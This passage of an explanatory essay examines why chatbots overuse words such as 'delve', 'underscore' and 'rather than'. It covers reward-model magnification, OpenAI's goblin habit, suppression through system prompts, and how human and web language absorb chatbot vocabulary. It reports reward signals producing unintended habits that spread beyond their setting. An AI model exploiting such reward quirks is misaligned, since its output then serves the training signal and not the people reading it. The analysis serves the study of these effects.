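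This seems at odds with OpenAI's experience, since Nerdy was also a playful mentor and its habit of mentioning goblins did spread. A further experiment suggests how both could be true. When the researchers first trained a model on goblins with no special instruction, then trained it under another instruction, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8 on average. OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position once goblins had entered their general fine-tuning data.

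The comparison is loose. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with the word in every example, whereas OpenAI's models learned it through reinforcement learning from a signal that only tended to favour it. The open models were also far smaller than OpenAI's. Still, the study shows, in models that anyone can examine, that mentions of goblins can spread from one setting to all others and that earlier training affects how far they spread.

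It also offers a way to stop them. The researchers added a penalty for any change in how the model behaves without special instructions. Goblins then appeared in 6.1% of the Llama model's answers under other instructions, down from 50.5%, and remained just as common under the instruction it was trained with. A company that wanted goblins in a nerdy personality could in principle have used this penalty to keep them there.

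### From goblins to "delve"

The goblin case confirms that a reward can create an unintended verbal habit and shows that the habit can outlast the setting that produced it. It also shows that a company with full access to its own training data can take months to find the cause. This removes the objection that developers would surely have noticed if a reward model had caused the overuse of "delve".

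The reward-model explanation requires that people had little or no preference for the word, and this case does not show that. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human ratings, and the published evidence fits either possibility. If people rated answers for playfulness and enjoyed the goblins, the training magnified a real human preference, as in the rater-preference explanation. If another model judged how well each answer fitted the instructions, the preference may have begun in that model, and perhaps no person ever liked the goblins.

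The Nerdy reward applied to one style of conversation, and the concentration of goblins in that style revealed the cause. OpenAI's 2022 recipe, by contrast, used a single reward model for every kind of request. If such a model gave higher scores to scholarly verbs like "delve", the effect would spread across all requests, and no small group of conversations would help identify the source.

The loop through fine-tuning data and the copying of answers from one chatbot to another are both more likely to explain why the habit lasted than how it began.

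OpenAI's method of comparing scores would also work for "delve". As a first test, researchers could have several open reward models score both versions in each of Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs from 2025. They could then put the scores on a scale that matches human choices in general, and compare the reward gaps with the gaps implied by the human choices on these pairs, which average about 0.1. If the reward models' gaps were much larger, the models would be exaggerating the preference before optimisation began. If the gaps were about the same size, any magnification would have to come from the optimisation itself.

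## How the favoured words change from model to model

By the summer of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, "delves" had largely disappeared from the output of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Juzek and Ward (2024) gave it the same summaries from which GPT-3.5 had written its scientific abstracts and counted the focal words again. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | PubMed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
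|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183.2 | 23.0 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 38.9 | 17.6 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163.0 | 316.1 |
| garnered | 2.7 | 20.8 | 173.2 |
| emphasizing | 9.9 | 138.2 | 367.6 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60.4 | 1,048.9 |
| underscore | 7.9 | 18.1 | 1,365.1 |

GPT-4o mini used the 21 focal words almost four times as often as GPT-3.5 overall, at about 4,250 per million words compared with 1,100. "Delves", the most famous of them, fell by 87%, though GPT-4o mini still used it about 70 times as often as PubMed authors do. "Underscore" became 75 times as common, and its three forms together reached about 2,700 per million words, or roughly one for every two abstracts of 200 words.

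Juzek and Ward warn that the change could partly be an artefact, because GPT-3.5 had written the summaries. But GPT-3.5 itself used "underscore" only 18 times per million when working from the same summaries, so the summaries can hardly explain the rise. The researchers also told the newer model that it was "a world-leading scientist", but they saw no noticeable difference when they compared that instruction with a plainer one in GPT-4o, using 500 abstracts for each.

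In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several GPT models polish human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top of the words that the early models added. According to the July 2026 version of the study, later GPT models remove it, leaving it rarer than in the human originals. *Beyond Via* reports that newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's favour "via" and "beyond" when they write titles for papers, and that both words became unusually common in real arXiv titles from 2025.

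### What the models of 2026 overuse

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compared 1.2 million words of human and chatbot prose, for which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok wrote versions of the magazine's own articles. The chatbots no longer used "delve", and "tapestry" had become less common. They now overused "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", along with abstract nouns such as "expansion". Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than the human writers or any other chatbot in the study.

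The chatbots worked from AI-generated summaries of the articles, and some of this vocabulary could have come from those summaries. The Economist's plain house style would also make almost any other writer look wordy, although the journalists checked their results against American news reports and popular novels.

The largest comparison is by Graphite, a marketing company. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with articles on the same topics by nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a group of well-known markers of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers did, and em dashes 88% less often, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often as the human writers, and Claude Opus 5 made comparisons of the form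 "less X, more Y" 82 times as often. The biggest of these ratios are the most extreme results of a search through a huge number of phrases, and they involve patterns that people rarely use.

About 65% of the markers that Druck found belonged to only one company's models. The markers also changed quickly within a company. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, successive OpenAI models, shared only 45% of the markers found in either. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

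The Economist concluded that chatbot prose gets closer to human prose with every update. Druck's data support this for Claude, whose overall choice of words moved closer to the human articles between Opus 4 and Opus 5. But the choice of words in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was further from the human articles than GPT-4.1's.

### The spread of "rather than"

Academic research confirms that corrective phrases have become more common. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had models write whole research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. None of their instructions contained "rather than". The table shows how often "rather than" and the pattern "X, not Y" appeared per 1,000 words when the titles and abstracts came from 2019 papers.

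| Writer | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B (after all post-training) | 0.04 | 0.00 |

(The Claude and Tülu figures come from 45 of the 200 source papers, for which the human rates were 0.07 and 0.06.)

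GPT-4o, released in 2024, used "rather than" about as often as people did, but GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often. OpenAI's models therefore began overusing the phrase after GPT-4o, probably while the company was getting rid of "delve".

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) examined "not X but Y" and similar constructions in short texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used these constructions 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in speeches by Lincoln, Jefferson and others. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 in answers by people. Boggia concludes that the models overuse them where they flatter an audience and underuse them elsewhere.

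The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Boggia checked an Italian version of the counting program by hand and found that 82% of its matches in chatbot text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text. If the English version makes similar errors, the true rates in informal answers would be nearly equal, at about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people, while the gap in speeches would grow from twofold to about elevenfold. Neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres at once, so the study is mainly a reminder that how strong a habit is depends on the genre.

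A high rate is also weak evidence that the individual uses are wrong. Peng and colleagues used another model to classify 307 uses of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" by five commercial chatbots. Only four were defective, for instance because they denied something true, but 53% were unnecessary, usually because nobody had suggested X or the answer had already dismissed it. In a small human sample of 33 uses, a third were unnecessary.

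### Why the famous words receded

Developers can tell a chatbot to avoid a word. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an instruction that Anthropic gave to Claude Fable 5.1: "Claude avoids saying 'genuinely', 'honestly', or 'straightforward'." According to *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, an earlier Claude Sonnet model had this rule when Anthropic's other models did not. OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex was a similar instruction. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that these instructions apply to its website and apps but not to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. This can mislead researchers, since a study that collects texts through the API may find words that ordinary users seldom see.

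No public document shows that OpenAI acted against "delve" in this way, although Yakura and colleagues believe that it reacted to the publicity. The best evidence for some form of suppression is that models came to use the word less often than people do. If training had merely stopped rewarding "delve", its use should have drifted back towards the human rate. For it to become rarer than that, something must have discouraged it, or a new favourite such as "explores" must have taken its place. Deliberate suppression fits all three explanations equally well, because a company can remove a word without knowing why its model preferred it.

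Raters could also have caused the decline in "delve". In Juzek and Ward's 2024 experiment, people chose the abstract with "delve" in its first sentence only 42% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to distrust the word. Preference tuning magnifies dislikes as well as likes. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, a choice rate of 42% would cut a word's odds by 96%. Use of "delves" actually fell by 87% between the two OpenAI models. This account fits the rater-preference explanation, since the chatbot's vocabulary would be changing with people's taste.

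However, "delve" became notorious only in March and April 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July, so any new judgements by raters would have had to enter its training within about three months. "Intricate" was also on published lists of ChatGPT words by then, yet its rate almost doubled. Later models dropped "intricate" too, so wary raters may have had more influence on those.

The other words in Juzek and Ward's table make it unconvincing to attribute the fall in "delves" to a change of annotators. Supporters of the dialect explanation could note that Remotasks closed to Nigerian annotators in March 2024 and that "delves" fell soon afterwards. But a change of annotators should then also explain the rise in "underscore" and "underscores", and there is no known variety of English in which people use these words anything like 2,400 times per million. Regional English also changes over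 decades, whereas these rates changed by a factor of 75 between two models. A company can replace its annotators much faster than a dialect changes, but the new annotators' English would still have to resemble the new model's.

### Why others took their place

Wariness and suppression explain why a word declines but not why "underscore" or "rather than" replaces it. Raters may have liked these expressions too. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this for "rather than" in four public sets of preference data, adjusting for answer length. In the two sets judged by people, the odds of an answer being chosen were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained the phrase. In the two judged by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they were only 0.99 and 1.09 times as high.

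The human figures correspond to people choosing the answer with "rather than" roughly 55% to 58% of the time, a stronger preference than anyone has measured for the focal words. With β at 0.1, preference tuning would make the phrase about 9 to 23 times as common, which includes GPT-6 Sol's 18-fold excess. The match may be a coincidence, because OpenAI's β is unknown and answers with "rather than" may be better in other ways, such as drawing finer distinctions.

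Reward models also tend to score sentences with "rather than" higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from research papers and replaced each "rather than" clause with one of the same length that made no contrast. Four open reward models, all from one family, scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases. Because each sentence had only one replacement, the test cannot fully separate the effect of the clause's form from that of its content. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency in Mandarin. Three of the five reward models they tested scored "not X, but Y" above the reordered "Y, not X" in 73% to 78% of comparisons between versions of equal general quality. One of the other two tended to score the reordered version higher.

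Comparing answers in pairs may encourage this kind of overuse. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a single "rather than" can look careful, and that the phrase becomes irritating only when repeated through a long text or across many texts. A rater who sees only two answers cannot mark the chatbot down for using the phrase in its last hundred replies. The same would be true of "delves", which seems absurd only when it appears in every second abstract.

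A steady human preference cannot explain why the change happened when it did. GPT-4o also learned from people's choices, but it used "rather than" no more often than human authors did. Something in OpenAI's training must have changed after GPT-4o, and one possibility is a new reward signal. Developers increasingly reward models for honesty and for not overstating their claims, and a model can easily seem careful by mentioning a stronger claim and rejecting it. Zamaraeva and colleagues could test part of this idea because the creators of UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, had given models randomly chosen instructions. Models told to be honest had 1.15 times the odds of using "rather than", and 1.34 times the odds of using "not X but Y", compared with models told to be helpful. But models told to state their level of confidence were slightly less likely to use either phrase.

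The effect on "rather than" is small, and it comes from instructions given to models from 2023, while the theory is about rewards used to train much later models. But if a reward for honesty did produce the phrase unintentionally, the case would resemble OpenAI's goblins and support the reward-model explanation. The human-rated data suggest that the reward would have reinforced a phrase people already mildly liked.

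Fine-tuning data could change the vocabulary just as abruptly. When a company replaces example answers written by an old model with answers from a newer one, or filters out those containing a notorious word, the next model learns from a different mix of words. Such a change fits the dialect explanation only if people wrote the new examples in their own English. The Tülu 3 figures in the table show that neither fine-tuning nor preference tuning necessarily produces "rather than", so the specific data and rewards must matter.

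Suppressing one expression may also lead to more use of another. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words and "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. However, the model seldom replaced one form directly with the other in individual sentences.

For most of this turnover, the tone has changed much less than the words. "Delves", "underscore" and "consequences" all belong to formal written English, which fits Juzek and Ward's suggestion that raters reward academic-sounding answers in general. Many words can provide that tone, and which one becomes a habit may depend on small differences in the starting model.

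### The human baseline moves too

These comparisons need a sample of ordinary human English, but chatbots are changing that too. Yakura and colleagues looked for the change in speech, where people cannot paste in a chatbot's sentence. They transcribed 737,083 hours of podcasts and used a classifier to keep only unscripted conversation. For each word ChatGPT favours, they chose words it does not favour and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked that of the favoured word before ChatGPT's release. They used the difference between the two after the release to estimate ChatGPT's influence.

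In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was about 30% more common in podcasts on education and business, but no more common in those on sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a clear margin. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various false, earlier release dates, they found almost no such effect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites another analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech that had the same result.

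Speakers then began to use "delve" less. By early 2026 it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts, and 35% less common in a sample covering all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected rates. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) reports that style words in computer science abstracts also rise and then fall in use far more often than they did before chatbots.

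In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people pick up everyday words from a chatbot without noticing, but the delay was only minutes, so it doesn't show that they keep those words for years.

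On the web, much of the change comes from chatbots' own text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English pages through an AI detector. It flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector had flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, which gives a rough idea of how often it wrongly flags pages. The figure of a third is less certain because Pew could date only 10% to 15% of pages, and these are not a random selection.

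Among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, the use of 27 typical chatbot words rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 25.7 in early 2024, then barely changed, reaching 26.0 in early 2026. Over the latter two years, the share of .com pages flagged as AI-written more than doubled. The plateau would make sense if chatbots were writing more of the web but using the old words less, although the list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". Em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words over the same two years, even though the newest ChatGPT models rarely use them. Pages from earlier models stay online, so changes in chatbots' style take time to show up across the web.

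This feedback makes it harder to work out where a new model's vocabulary comes from. A base model trained on the web of 2026 has millions of pages written by chatbots in its training data. If it uses "underscore" often before any post-training, a comparison with the finished chatbot will show only a small increase. The training text will then seem to be the cause, even though the word may be common in that text because the raters or reward model of an earlier chatbot favoured it.

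Tests of the dialect explanation face a similar problem. A new collection of Nigerian or American English would include language from people who have picked up words from ChatGPT and from others who now avoid them. Researchers can use older collections, but those represent current English less well each year. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent point of comparison.

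The raters have changed too, because chatbots have made words like "intricate" familiar to some people and suspect to others. OpenAI's records of its raters' original choices would avoid this problem, but the company has not published them.
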